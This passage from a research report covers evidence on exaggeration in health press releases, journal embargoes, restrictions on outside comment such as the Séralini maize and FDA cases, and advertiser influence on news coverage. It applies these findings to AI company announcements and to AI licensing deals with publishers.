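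A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the test. Suppose the wording of the release caused the whole as-treated gap of 28 percentage points for main claims. The share of releases with a matching claim differed by only 9 points between the randomised groups, so the news should differ by about 0.09 × 28 = 2.5 points. The trial found 2. For headlines, the same calculation gives 0.06 × 28 = 1.7 points, and the trial found 4. The small randomised effects are therefore compatible with releases strongly influencing the news. But the result for main claims is also compatible with no influence, and the trial was not sensitive enough to distinguish between the two.

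The as-treated gap is much larger, but it is only a correlation. Press offices decided which releases were cautious, and they may have decided differently for different kinds of study. A scientist who insists on "may" in the release probably also insists on it in interviews. Cautious releases could also attract more specialist reporters, who would have been careful anyway. Adams and colleagues reply that the mechanism is known, because journalists read press releases. This makes a causal explanation plausible, but it does not show how much of the 28-point gap comes from the wording.

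The result for added statements about cause is harder to explain away. These were mostly caveats, such as that an observational study cannot show that wine caused the cancers. Hardly any news item contained one unless the press release did, even though reporters could in principle have worked out the limitation from the paper.

Caution did not appear to reduce news coverage. The share of releases that made the news was 55% both with and without the suggestion to match claims to evidence. It was 53% with the suggested statements about cause and 56% without them, which was not a significant difference.

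News stories seem less likely to repeat a press release's caveats than its exaggerations. About 80% of stories repeated an exaggerated causal claim from a release, but only 20% of news items in the trial included a caveat about cause when the release had one. Sumner and colleagues' 2016 study, which defined caveats more loosely, found a share of 46%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the exaggerations were in the opening lines and the caveats usually came further down, where a hurried reporter may stop reading or an editor may cut.

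Press offices can change their habits. The 2020 study by Bratton and colleagues compared releases from the six months after the first Sumner paper appeared, in December 2014, with releases from the same months a year earlier. The share with overstated causal claims fell from 28% to 13%. The publicity around the paper may have caused the fall, but the rate in 2011 had been 19%, so 2014 may simply have been a bad year. The share of news stories with such claims fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues show why a large change in releases produces a smaller one in the news. If about 70% of stories overstate the claim after an overstated release and 15% do so after any other, the expected share in 2014 is

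0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%,

and in 2015 it is

0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%.

Some stories exaggerate whatever the release contains, so better releases can remove only part of the problem.

### Outside experts

A reporter who calls an outside expert might catch errors in the release. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, tested this on the 668 British stories from 2011 and 185 Dutch stories from 2015. Only about 7% of all the stories quoted an outside expert who was not already quoted in the release, while 64% of the British stories copied a quotation from the release.

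Among the stories that could be checked for exaggeration, 172 of the 612 without an outside expert exaggerated the causal claim (28%), compared with 6 of the 46 with one (13%). The odds of exaggeration were therefore 2.6 times as high without an expert, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 6.3. If one more of the 46 stories had exaggerated the claim, the interval would include 1, meaning no difference. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats stories based on the same release as independent.

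The expert may not be the cause of the difference, either. Reporters who call outside experts may be more experienced, have more time or work for more careful outlets. But stories with a new quotation from anyone, including the study's own author, were exaggerated about as often as stories without one (28% and 26%), even though getting any new quotation takes some effort. This suggests that time is not the whole explanation.

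Bossema and colleagues also did not account for whether the releases behind the 46 stories were exaggerated. In the first British study, 18% of the stories that followed accurate releases were exaggerated. If all 46 stories had followed accurate releases, about eight would have been exaggerated at that rate, close to the six that Bossema and colleagues found. This is an extreme case, but it shows that differences between releases could explain most of the gap even if the experts had no effect.

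The study could also have missed a real benefit because the coders recorded only the strongest causal statement in each story. When the BBC reported that chocolate might protect the heart, it also quoted a British Heart Foundation dietician, who warned that the research was no basis for advising people to eat lots of it. Her warning would have helped readers without changing the story's score. The study also couldn't count cases in which an expert persuaded a reporter to drop a weak story.

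The outside experts quoted in news stories sometimes lack relevant expertise or have conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of interest and expertise of independent commenters in news stories* (Wang, Grey and Bolland, 2017) examined 591 stories about research in seven leading medical journals and found independent comment in 92 of them (16%). A quarter of the commenters had neither clinical nor academic expertise in the subject. About a third of the comments came from people with a financial conflict of interest, which the stories disclosed only a third of the time. More than half involved an academic conflict, such as a record of campaigning for the treatment. Comments were favourable in 34 of 35 cases where the study's findings suited the commenter's academic position, but in only 3 of 19 where they did not. A count of stories with outside comment will therefore overstate how much independent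 checking took place.

### What carries over to AI announcements

News stories repeat the main claim of an announcement at about the strength the announcement gave it. This is the finding most likely to apply to AI. The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) compared papers in several fields, including computer science, with news and tweets about them, and found that the reports were typically more general and more sensational than the papers.

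People discussing the search for life beyond Earth, like those discussing AI, often talk about what may soon be possible. Albergaria, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere*, found promises of progress towards discovering such life in 6% of papers, 23% of press releases and 21% of news stories. Here too, the increase came between the paper and the press release. Outside experts did not reliably temper the optimism. Of the 56 stories containing such promises, 20 attributed one to an outside expert and 16 to an author of the study. A reporter who asks another AI researcher about a company's optimistic forecast may likewise hear a second one.

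The results on coverage apply less well to AI companies. A university has to compete for reporters' attention, and about half of the health releases got no coverage. Outlets will probably cover a flagship AI model however the company words its post. An exaggerated capability claim could also win an AI company customers and investors even if it brought no extra stories. The trial suggests that a company could state the limits of its tests prominently without losing coverage. But the press offices in the trial had volunteered, and they still rejected about four in ten of the suggested changes to main claims.

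Exaggeration would also be harder to measure in AI news, which has no exact counterpart to the step from correlation to cause. The nearest is perhaps the step from a test score to a claim about real work, as when a model that passes a medical exam is said to be able to replace a doctor. A researcher could check launch posts and news stories against the system card, much as Sumner and colleagues checked press releases and news stories against the paper. But the company writes both the launch post and the system card. Yavchitz and colleagues found that most of the spin began in the papers, even after peer review, so a system card without such review could be an even weaker standard.

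These methods would also detect an inflated benefit in an AI launch post more easily than an omitted danger. Leaving out a side effect would not count as exaggeration on the seven-point scale. Yavchitz and colleagues did check whether releases about clinical trials mentioned safety, and only 24 of 70 did.

None of these studies compares embargoed releases with others, so they show the effect of an information subsidy but not of the timing rules that may come with it. They also need a public document to check the release against, and commercial announcements often lack one. Kuriya, Schneid and Bell (2008), in *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research*, looked at 235 research announcements from ten large drug companies. More than half reported results presented at scientific meetings, and a fifth did not make clear where the data came from.

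Companies can also stay silent about an unfavourable assessment that only they and a regulator have seen. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 letters in which the US regulator refused to begin reviewing a drug application. They worked at the agency and could read the letters in full. The agency generally may not publish such letters while the drug remains unapproved, but the companies may. The companies disclosed the existence of 16 letters and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal. A reporter with only the companies' announcements would not have known that most of the letters existed.

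## Embargoed science news: surveys, newspaper studies and cases where outside comment was barred

Journals release so much science news under embargo that researchers struggle to find comparable news released without one. Kiernan (2006), in *Embargoed Science*, surveyed 25 US daily newspapers and interviewed reporters in depth about their work. He describes how a few elite journals give hundreds or even thousands of journalists access to each issue several days early, and how stories from that issue fill newspapers and broadcasts when the embargo lifts. Kiernan argues that the system encourages pack journalism, shields outlets from competition and leads reporters to relay science news uncritically from a few sources.

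Simultaneous publication is not evidence of poor checking, because 25 reporters could each consult a different expert and still publish at the same minute. It matters more that they pick the same few papers, since other research then goes unreported. The embargo may not be the reason, because editors also like famous journals and a press release makes a paper much easier to cover. *Research articles promoted in embargo e-mails receive higher citations and altmetrics* (Lemke, Brede and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which about 80% and 84% of the journal articles that newspapers covered had first appeared in a press release.

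Suppose that 15 of the 25 newspapers ran the same story from Nature one Thursday. To measure the embargo's effect, we would need to know how many would have run it if Nature had issued the same press release without advance notice. The answer could be five, which would support Kiernan, or it could be 14. He had no embargo-free group for comparison, so he could describe how reporters behave under embargoes but not establish how they would behave without them.

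### Time to check, on paper and in practice

For *Mapping the Field*, Williams and Clifford (2009) sent a survey to 97 specialist science, health, environment and technology journalists in the British national media and interviewed 47 current and former specialists. Nearly nine in ten of the 42 who replied to the survey said their workload had grown over the previous five years.

| Statement put to the journalists | Agreed | Disagreed |
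|---|---|---|
| I have less time for checks than I used to | 46% | 31% |
| I have enough time for adequate checks | 61% | 22% |
| I cannot research many stories as much as I would like | 68% | 14% |
| Most of my stories begin with me contacting a source | 23% | 46% |
| The internet has cut the time a story takes | 83% | 7% |

Each percentage is based on 40 or 41 answers, so the 22% who lacked time for adequate checks were nine people. Reporters may also be reluctant to admit publishing things they have not checked.

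In the interviews, which bear more directly on embargoes, one newspaper journalist said he used to spend an afternoon on a Nature paper and phone people in the United States the night before. Now his editors could ask him to write it up for the website on the day, and he finished in an hour. His employer no longer gave him time to use the days of notice that Nature still provided. He wasn't proud of this, but he said Nature's press releases were reliable and it had not backfired much yet. Another journalist liked to get three independent opinions on a story but often settled for two or even one.

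Fear of missing a story also kept reporters covering the same stories. Some wrote stories they did not expect to see in print, so that the news desk could not blame them if a rival ran the same thing. When one reporter offered his editors an exclusive, they asked what time the embargo lifted. In a few cases, reporters gave their exclusives to competitors because their editors would take a story seriously only once someone else had it.

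Advance notice helped some specialists keep bad stories out of the news. When a health journalist learned that a weak study was about to be published, she would write a brief against it for the planning meeting, before her editors could read about it elsewhere. Counting caveats in published stories would not measure this benefit.

### The argument over ordinary embargoes

At a world conference of science journalists in 2009, Kiernan urged reporters to abandon embargoes. Richard Horton, whose own journal, The Lancet, uses them, accused journalists of selling out to "publicity masquerading as science". Yong (2009) reported the debate in *Does science journalism falter or flourish under embargo?* and sided with the defenders. An embargo, he argued, only limits when people can publish, and its critics were really objecting to biased press releases and overworked newsrooms, which abolishing embargoes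 would not fix. Fiona Fox, who runs Britain's Science Media Centre, objected that Kiernan had not shown that embargoes caused a loss of investigative reporting. When pushed, Kiernan conceded that the real problem was competition between outlets and their editors' demand for timely stories.

Advance notice lets a reporter plan the week, compare forthcoming papers and find people to assess them. Yong adds that broadcasters need it to send out film crews. Kiernan replies that journalists cover tax bills and Supreme Court rulings, which can be just as complex, without notice. The comparison is not quite fair, because a court reporter can follow a case for months before the ruling, while a scientific paper may be new to everyone outside the team. Kiernan's better argument is that a reporter with a week's notice may fit the work in between other stories and make the same mistakes as one with a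 day. The Cardiff interviews support this, as does the rarity of outside experts in the health stories that Bossema and colleagues studied, many of which probably began with an embargoed paper.

Embargoes are also supposed to help small outlets. According to Wenner (2002), in *News You Can't Use*, many science and medical journalists value them because they put news organisations of different sizes on a more equal footing. Physics Today's *Who Broke the Embargo* counters that outlets are just as equal when nobody gets the news early. They would all start at the same time, but a newspaper with six science reporters can digest a difficult paper in an afternoon more easily than a newspaper with one, so advance notice should help the smaller paper if it receives it. In January 2016 the California Institute of Technology had evidence of a new giant planet and gave early access to only a dozen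 reporters. Scientific American recounts that Pallab Ghosh of the BBC complained that everyone else on a news deadline had no chance to speak to the researchers, get independent views or digest the paper properly.

Yong thinks the winning argument for embargoes is that they increase the volume of coverage. Without them, important findings would still make the news, but a pleasant study of how sticklebacks learn would probably get little coverage, because other newspapers would lose interest once one had printed it. Kiernan agrees that coverage would fall, but he told WNYC Studios' *Embargoed Science* that fewer stories about journal articles would be "an excellent idea" because many of the findings may not hold up.

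*Science in the News* (Parthasarathy, 2006), an editorial in PLoS Biology, reports that readers downloaded a paper about singing mice more than 40,000 times in a week after wide press coverage. The paper's lead author thought the attention disproportionate. But the journal is free to read, and a schoolteacher with no money for subscriptions wrote to say that her pupils would hear the recordings the next day. Parthasarathy defends embargoes partly because anyone who doubts a news story can open the free paper as soon as the story appears. She also acknowledges that embargoes give journals free marketing.

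Some publishers, such as the American Geophysical Union, do not use embargoes, and physicists routinely post preprints, papers that they make public before peer review. Ivan Oransky, who runs the blog Embargo Watch, thinks preprints offer a glimpse of a world without embargoes, according to the US association of science writers, NASW (2016). Embargoes are not universal in medicine either. Kiernan surveyed the editors of 120 medical journals for a 2014 study, and 67% of those who replied said that their journals regularly offered reporters embargoed material, as Lemke and colleagues note. Science news can evidently survive without embargoes, though this does not show whether reporters check it more or less carefully.

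Defenders of embargoes worry that early coverage could disrupt peer review. The Conversation's *The logic of journal embargoes* warns that a news story could pressure authors to show their data while reviewers are still reading the paper. Kiernan's proposal largely avoids this problem, because he would let everyone discuss a paper once peer review is complete. Weeks or months can pass between that point and publication, as Parthasarathy admits, so the day a finding becomes news is somewhat arbitrary.

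Oransky's own remedy needs no change by the journals. In a piece that the NASW quoted, he argued that embargoes would lose much of their power if journalists stopped believing they had to publish the minute a study came out. This would work if all journalists stopped rushing together, but a reporter who waited alone would publish after competitors.

### The experiment nobody has run

The closest thing to a controlled study, by Lemke and colleagues, measured how much attention articles received. The researchers took 715 articles from 2016 and 2017 that publishers had promoted in embargo e-mails to journalists. They matched each with a randomly chosen article from the same journal and month that the e-mails had not mentioned. Three to four years later, the promoted articles had more citations and scored higher on all eight other measures of attention. The differences were particularly large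 for mentions in mainstream media and blogs and on Twitter and Facebook.

This study is better evidence about promotion than about embargoes, although Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, called it the first work to assess the embargo's influence. Both groups of papers came from journals that use embargoes. Journals presumably promote the papers they expect to interest people, so the promoted papers might have attracted more attention anyway. The researchers did not examine whether the news stories were accurate or quoted anyone who had not worked on the paper.

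Lemke and colleagues describe a 1991 quasi-experimental study of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine, in which a strike stood in for random assignment. Articles that the New York Times had covered went on to receive more citations than similar articles it had not covered. Articles it wrote about during the strike, when the newspaper did not reach its readers, had no such advantage. If the journalists chose stories in the same way throughout, the publicity must have produced the extra citations.

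In September 2016, an attacker broke into EurekAlert, a service that gives journalists advance copies of papers and press releases, and someone offered two embargoed papers to a journalist at the German newspaper Die Welt. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs the service, shut it down. The public pages returned after almost two weeks, but the restricted pages were still offline on 21 September, according to Science|Business's *Leading science news service compromised by cyberattack* (2016).

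A researcher could compare how often stories contained outside comment before, during and after the shutdown, using journals that run their own press sites as a control group. The comparison would be flawed because the shutdown was short and, for part of it, reporters lost public press releases as well as advance notice. Nobody appears to have published such a study, or any other experiment or quasi-experiment on whether embargoes make reporters check claims more or less thoroughly. The cases below are weaker evidence, but in each one a source kept the usual embargo and also restricted whom reporters could consult.

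### The Séralini maize study

In September 2012 Gilles-Eric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France, announced that genetically modified maize had harmed rats. For two years his team had fed the rats maize that resists the weedkiller glyphosate. The team reported that these rats developed many more tumours and died earlier than rats on an ordinary diet. A book and a film accompanied the paper.

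Only selected journalists saw the paper early, and each had to sign a confidentiality agreement that barred them from discussing it with other scientists before the embargo expired. Nature was not among the chosen outlets but saw the agreement. A journalist whose premature disclosure called the release of the study into question could be liable for "a refund of the cost of the study", which the agreement put at several million euros. It is unclear whether a court would have enforced this, but few reporters would have wanted to take the risk.

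A specialist who had the paper could easily see its faults. Séralini had used ten rats of each sex in each treatment group. International guidelines treat ten as enough for a 90-day test on young rats, but recommend at least 50 for a two-year cancer study. He had also used a strain that often develops tumours spontaneously. As an illustration, if half of such rats got tumours whatever they ate, a group of ten would have seven or more rats with tumours about 17% of the time by chance alone. With four groups, this would happen in at least one of them slightly more than half the time. Séralini replied that he had not designed the study to test for cancer and that the maker of the maize had also used ten rats per group in its own, shorter tests.

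The day before publication, several British reporters got round the agreement by telling the Science Media Centre, which collects comments from scientists and sends them to journalists, that a paper on harm to rodents from modified maize was coming. They did not send a copy. Sheldon writes on the Centre's website that a French magazine then broke the embargo, which gave scientists a few more hours with the paper. The Centre approached more than fifty academics and published every response it received, all of them critical.

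Jump (2012), in *Research intelligence*, followed the British coverage. Apart from the Daily Mail, only the Daily Telegraph and the Financial Times ran the story in print, and both used the Centre's quotations. Fox had also heard that several television news programmes dropped the story after reading the quotations. The Mail's headline linked "Frankenfoods" to cancer, and criticism appeared only in the last three of the article's 22 paragraphs. The Mail also quoted a scientist from King's College London who was shocked by the findings. He sat on the scientific council of the organisation that had collaborated on the study, and Séralini was the council's president, so it would have been wrong to count him as outside comment just because he worked at another university.

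In France the story was "front-page news everywhere", in Fox's words, and the government ordered an inquiry. Sheldon concludes that British coverage was far better because reporters there had the scientists' responses. He may be right, but other differences could explain the contrast. Séralini was a French scientist with a French book to promote, which would have made the story bigger in France under any terms, and public feeling about modified crops may have differed. Both descriptions of the French coverage also come from people who spoke for the Centre and had reason to be proud of its work. The same embargo applied in both countries, so at best the contrast shows the value of quick expert comment, not the effect of the embargo. A proper comparison would need a count of stories in each country and some idea of how each press normally treats such claims.

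The first official correction came about two weeks later, in early October, when the European and German food safety agencies each judged that the data did not support the conclusions. The journal later retracted the paper, and Séralini's team republished it. By then the claim had strengthened calls in Europe for tighter rules or bans.

### The US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used close-hold embargoes more than once to announce official policy. After reporters protested about the 2011 episode, the agency adopted a written policy that let them show embargoed material to outsiders who also agreed to the embargo. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, later obtained records showing that the agency had broken it.

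In January 2014 FDA staff planned the launch of an advertising campaign against youth smoking. They would invite ten reporters from leading outlets to a briefing and forbid them to contact anyone outside the agency for comment. The plan described the briefing as "an opportunity to shape the news stories", according to Seife's investigation in Scientific American. When the embargo lifted, the first stories contained almost no independent comment. National Public Radio (NPR), which published hours later, included some, and CNN added some in a midday update. As the economic models predict, unchecked stories came first and outside comment came later.

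In April the agency did the same with its proposed rules on electronic cigarettes, which were much more controversial. An NPR reporter asked for permission to do some independent reporting. The agency flatly refused, and the reporter accepted the terms anyway. When reporters who had not been chosen, including one from Fox News, asked when the rules were coming, press officers suggested that they subscribe to FDA announcements. The first Associated Press story quoted only two FDA officials. An updated version included outside comment but still didn't mention that a federal court had rebuked the agency over an earlier attempt to regulate e-cigarettes.

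Only the New York Times told its readers about the restriction. An FDA official complained to the reporter, who apologised. Scientific American's *In Washington Speak, Censorship Is Called “Transparency”* quotes another message, in which a press officer wrote that if editors had a problem with such terms, "we'll have to rethink how we engage". The agency had also threatened to exclude from future briefings anyone who approached outsiders early. These messages show the FDA using future access to discipline reporters, though the Times still disclosed the restriction.

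The FDA sometimes planned to let reporters speak to outsiders it had chosen. A July 2013 memo about arsenic in food proposed that reporters contact only third parties the agency had briefed. It also proposed that the agency ask people or organisations to speak in support of its announcement. Seife could not establish whether the briefed third parties and these supporters were the same.

A well-meant list of approved experts can do similar harm. In 2014 the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics told a dozen reporters that researchers had detected gravitational waves from the early universe. The reporters could consult only scientists who had already seen the papers, and the centre's list named theoreticians but no experimentalists. The signal turned out to come from cosmic dust, a mistake that only an experimentalist was likely to spot, according to Scientific American.

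The FDA argued in its defence that its announcements are technical and that early briefings help reporters understand them. In *Seife v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, the lawsuit over the records, an official credited the agency's communications strategy with helping to attract more than 135,000 public comments on the proposed tobacco rule. This supports early briefings but does not justify forbidding outside comment. The response also suggests that one-sided coverage on the first day did limited harm in this case, since the public had time to comment and the rule did not become final for two years.

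In January 2017 the FDA told the Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ) that agency staff must never use close-hold embargoes. AHCJ reported that the official who wrote the letter blamed earlier breaches on confusion about the rules in a large agency. That may be part of the explanation, but according to Scientific American the agency's public affairs leaders had wanted the restrictions "to be communicated verbally", which would leave less of a record.

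It is hard to tell whether the practice has stopped. In August 2021 a judge let the agency withhold most of the records still in dispute, because they showed staff deliberating about announcements they had not yet made. She ordered it to release a few about its response to news already published, according to the Department of Justice's *Seife v. FDA* (2021). Later that year a freelance journalist requested records of any close-hold embargoes since 2019. The agency found 3,380 pages that might be relevant, according to correspondence in *FDA Close-Hold Embargoes (2019-2021)* (Miller, 2021), but they may contain only staff reminding one another of the ban.

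### The term that does the damage

The restriction on sources seems to do much more harm than the restriction on timing. Séralini's critics needed only a few hours with the paper to find its main faults, and an ordinary embargo would have let reporters consult them before publishing. The FDA's own written policy would have allowed the same kind of outside comment for stories about e-cigarettes. A fixed publication time is harmless, or even useful, when reporters can consult whomever they like, but a ban on outside comment removes that benefit and brings back the race to publish.

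An AI company could avoid much of this harm by letting reporters show its system card to experts they choose before launch. Those experts could then spot a misleading comparison or a missing test as quickly as the toxicologists noticed the ten rats. They would still miss faults that appear only when someone uses the model.

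## Advertisers and news coverage: what statistical studies found

An outlet may cover a company more favorably because the company pays for part of its journalism, even without any agreement about timing or sources. Economists have looked for this bias in newspapers and magazines that sell advertising to the companies they write about. Better coverage of advertisers doesn't by itself show that advertising caused it. A company with good products has more reason to advertise them and may also deserve better reviews, and a magazine's readers may like what its advertisers sell.

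### Fund recommendations

Mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it, suit this kind of research because their fees and returns are on record. Reuter and Zitzewitz's *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2005) examined mentions of funds from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines and two national newspapers. One of the magazines, *Money*, published a yearly list of 100 recommended funds. A fund had a 3.0% chance of making the list if its company advertised heavily in *Money* and a 1.3% chance if the company did not advertise there.

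Some of that gap would exist without any favouritism. Even Consumer Reports, which accepts no advertising, tended to recommend funds from companies that spent more than average on advertising elsewhere. If advertisers merely had better funds, it should not matter which publication they advertised in. Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore tested whether a company's spending in one publication predicted that publication's recommendations, after controlling for the company's total advertising and each fund's size, fees, past returns and rating.

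It did matter at all three magazines.

| Magazine | Share of advertising revenue from mutual funds | A fund's average chance of a positive mention | Increase per $1 million its company spent there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 percentage points |

By these estimates, advertising accounted for eight or nine of the 100 funds on Money's list and more than a fifth of the recommendations at the other two magazines.

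Companies may have advertised in Money because its readers particularly liked them. To check whether this explained the results, Reuter and Zitzewitz used an instrumental variable, something that predicts a company's advertising but should not affect its coverage in any other way. Their instrument was the company's advertising spending in the other two magazines, and the results were similar. They also found that companies were more likely to appear on the list if they had begun advertising in Money in the six months before it came out. Readers did not seem to want more news of every kind about advertisers, because advertising did not increase negative mentions. But readers of all three magazines may have liked the same companies, and Reuter and Zitzewitz accept that they cannot rule out every such explanation.

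They found no effect at the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal, where mutual funds supplied only 1.1% and 3.8% of advertising revenue. The newspapers may have had higher standards, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that any effect would have been too small to detect. A million dollars was about 0.7% of Money's yearly advertising revenue, 1.8% of SmartMoney's and 2.3% of Kiplinger's. For each 1% of revenue that a company supplied, its funds' chance of a mention therefore rose by between 54% and 59% at all three magazines. (The inputs are heavily rounded, so the close agreement is partly luck.) At either newspaper, a million dollars was less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. At the same rate, it would have raised a fund's chance by about 4%, which would be very hard to detect in the 201 Times columns. The Journal column mostly reported fund news and rarely recommended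 anything, which would also have made favouritism harder to detect.

The favouritism cost readers little money, since the advertisers' funds later performed about as well as the funds they displaced. A magazine choosing among hundreds of similar funds can favour an advertiser without much harm to readers, but a reporter who decides not to challenge a company's claim that its model is safe has no equally good alternative to print.

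This could have happened without orders from editors. One former reporter told Reuter and Zitzewitz that reporters commonly shortlisted funds by computer, then chose among them partly by which had senior people available to quote. Large advertisers made a point of meeting reporters. Advertising may therefore have worked partly through personal contact, much as in Xu's study of merger coverage. An AI company can arrange such contact without buying an advertisement. In earlier work, Reuter found another indirect effect at the magazine Wine Spectator. It scored advertisers' wines slightly higher than their ratings in a magazine without advertising would predict, and about half of the difference came from Wine Spectator's decisions about which wines to taste again.

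### Local companies in local newspapers

In June 2004 May Department Stores, of St. Louis, agreed to buy the Marshall Field's chain. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch quoted May's chief executive calling it "a banner day for May", while the Wall Street Journal pointed out that the price was well above what any analyst had predicted. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Gurun and Butler (2012) looked for the same contrast in more than 330,000 stories from 2002 to 2006, drawn from eight city newspapers, the Journal and the Dow Jones newswire. They measured the share of words in each story's opening paragraphs that a financial dictionary classes as negative.

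One study first compared how different outlets wrote about the same company in the same month, so that all of them were covering roughly the same news. After adjusting for each outlet's usual tone, it found that newspapers within 100 miles of the company's headquarters used about 0.5 fewer negative words per 100, a large difference given the average of 1.7.

Large employers got harsher coverage from local papers, the opposite of what we would expect if the papers were pleasing readers who work for the company. Another possible explanation is that overworked local reporters copy press releases, which are usually upbeat. Gurun and Butler expected reporters to do this most when a company's financial reports were hard to read, but companies with clearer reports got the gentler stories. They describe the evidence on this explanation as mixed.

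Local advertising predicted less negative coverage, though a company may also advertise more when it has good news. To account for this, Gurun and Butler again used an instrument, the average spending of other companies in the same industry. A company tends to buy more local newspaper advertising when its competitors do, whether or not its own news is good. By this method, a tenfold increase in local advertising reduced negative words by about 0.13 per 100. Advertising in national newspapers had no significant effect.

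The data record how much each company spent on advertising in local newspapers in total, but not which newspapers it paid, so a company could have advertised in Denver and received its gentle coverage in Boston. The instrument is also open to question, because a newspaper might go easy on a whole industry in the hope of winning its advertising. Gurun and Butler mention this possibility but think it less likely. In that case, advertising money would still be shaping the news, but the company's own spending would not be the cause.

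The arrival of the website Craigslist in Pittsburgh and St. Louis in October 2003 provided another test, because it competed for the classified advertisements that newspapers had relied on. Afterwards, the link between companies' local advertising and gentle coverage grew stronger at the two cities' papers. This comparison covers only two newspapers before and after Craigslist arrived, so other changes in those years may have contributed. But the result fits the idea that a paper that loses one source of income gives in more easily to the others.

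### Car recalls and sponsored articles

In both of these studies, readers might have wanted the same favourable stories as the advertisers. With car safety recalls, their interests conflict, because manufacturers want little attention and drivers need to know about the fault. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) compared manufacturers' advertising in US newspapers with those papers' coverage of recalls from 2000 to 2014. Papers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years.

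Here the innocent explanation would predict more coverage of recalls, not less. A manufacturer may well advertise most in cities where its cars are popular, but more of the paper's readers there own one, so a recall is bigger local news. This makes the result more convincing than the other two. Some doubt remains about places where the manufacturer also has a factory, since readers who work there may dislike the story too.

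Companies can also pay for sponsored content, articles that a publisher's commercial staff write for an advertiser in the style of news. *Agenda-Cutting Versus Agenda-Building* (Vargo and Amazeen, 2021) tracked 2,711 such articles that 27 large corporations bought in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between 2014 and 2019. Sponsorship seemed to slightly reduce later news coverage of the sponsor, and very rarely increased it.

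Coverage also fell at outlets that had received no money. Smaller outlets often follow the big newspapers, so the effect could have spread to them. But companies may also buy sponsored articles when they are already in trouble. For example, after the Times reported on possible asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's baby powder, the newspaper's commercial studio produced an article for the company about myths surrounding personal care products. News about a scandal usually fades anyway, at paid and unpaid outlets alike, so the decline could look like an effect of the sponsorship. The study also counted stories without measuring how critical they were.

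Advertisers seem to have influenced coverage in some cases but not in others. Vargo and Amazeen recount that the Daily Telegraph discouraged stories critical of the bank HSBC, which one executive called "an advertiser you literally cannot afford to offend". Critics also accused BuzzFeed of deleting articles that were unflattering to its advertisers. But the health news site STAT investigated the addictiveness of Purdue Pharma's opioids while carrying the company's sponsored articles. Reuter and Zitzewitz cite a 2004 study of companies that regulators had found guilty of accounting fraud. The press was no less likely to expose fraud in the industries that advertised most, although a comparison of whole industries could easily miss favours to single companies.

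### Whether competition and readers' money help

Ellman and Germano's model predicted that competition for readers would usually protect accuracy. This is supported by Beattie and colleagues' recall study, which found less bias where newspapers competed with one another for readers. The study also found more bias where online platforms competed with newspapers for advertising, which agrees with the Craigslist result.

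The finance magazines Money, Kiplinger's and SmartMoney were rivals, yet all three favoured their advertisers. Their readers could hardly have noticed the bias. Even with seven years of data and about 500 recommendations from a magazine, Reuter and Zitzewitz could estimate the recommended funds' yearly performance only to within a percentage point or so, and an ordinary investor sees far less data. A biased magazine will lose readers to a more accurate rival only if readers can tell which is which. People can judge whether a chatbot writes good emails but not whether it would help someone make a weapon, so competition is likely to do less to correct coverage of a model's dangers than coverage of its everyday usefulness.

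There is less evidence about income from readers. The outlets that depended least on fund advertising showed no measurable favouritism, but there were only two of them, and they differed from the magazines in many other ways. Outlets that are independent of advertisers can also be wrong. The US share funds that Consumer Reports recommended did slightly worse than average, though the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for risk.

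### What AI companies pay publishers

Outlets that cover technology earn money from advertising, subscriptions, events, and sponsored newsletters and podcasts. Sponsorship can be hard for readers to spot. Amazeen wrote in The Conversation that when she shared an oil industry group's sponsored article on Twitter, the label marking it as advertising disappeared. Outlets rarely publish what share of their revenue comes from AI companies, which one would want to know when applying the studies above.

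More is known about licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to train its models on a publisher's articles or to use them in a chatbot's answers. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed more than 40 of these by late November 2026, while a count by two marketing companies reached 91. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year in 2024, but some publishers got far more. Others sued, and several did both. The table gives examples from Press Gazette's list, which runs to the end of May 2026. (Perplexity makes an AI search engine, and Cohere is a Canadian AI company.)

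| Publisher | Has deals with | Is suing |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp (Wall Street Journal) | OpenAI, reportedly over $250 million across five years; Meta, up to $50 million a year | Perplexity |
| New York Times | Amazon, reportedly $20–25 million a year | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity |
| Condé Nast (Wired) | OpenAI, Amazon | Cohere |
| The Guardian | OpenAI, Google | Cohere |
| CNN | Meta | Perplexity |
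| Axios | OpenAI | – |
| Future (Tom's Guide) | OpenAI | – |
| Ziff Davis (CNET, PCMag) | – | OpenAI |

Amazon's payments are about 1% of the New York Times' 2024 revenue. That is close to the share of the paper's advertising revenue that mutual funds once supplied, with no detectable effect on its coverage. The comparison may understate Amazon's importance, because licensing old articles costs a publisher almost nothing, so the fee is nearly all profit. A small publisher may depend much more on a deal with an AI company. Digiday reports that OpenAI's three-year agreement with Axios included money to open four local newsrooms, the first time OpenAI had funded a newsroom as part of such a deal.

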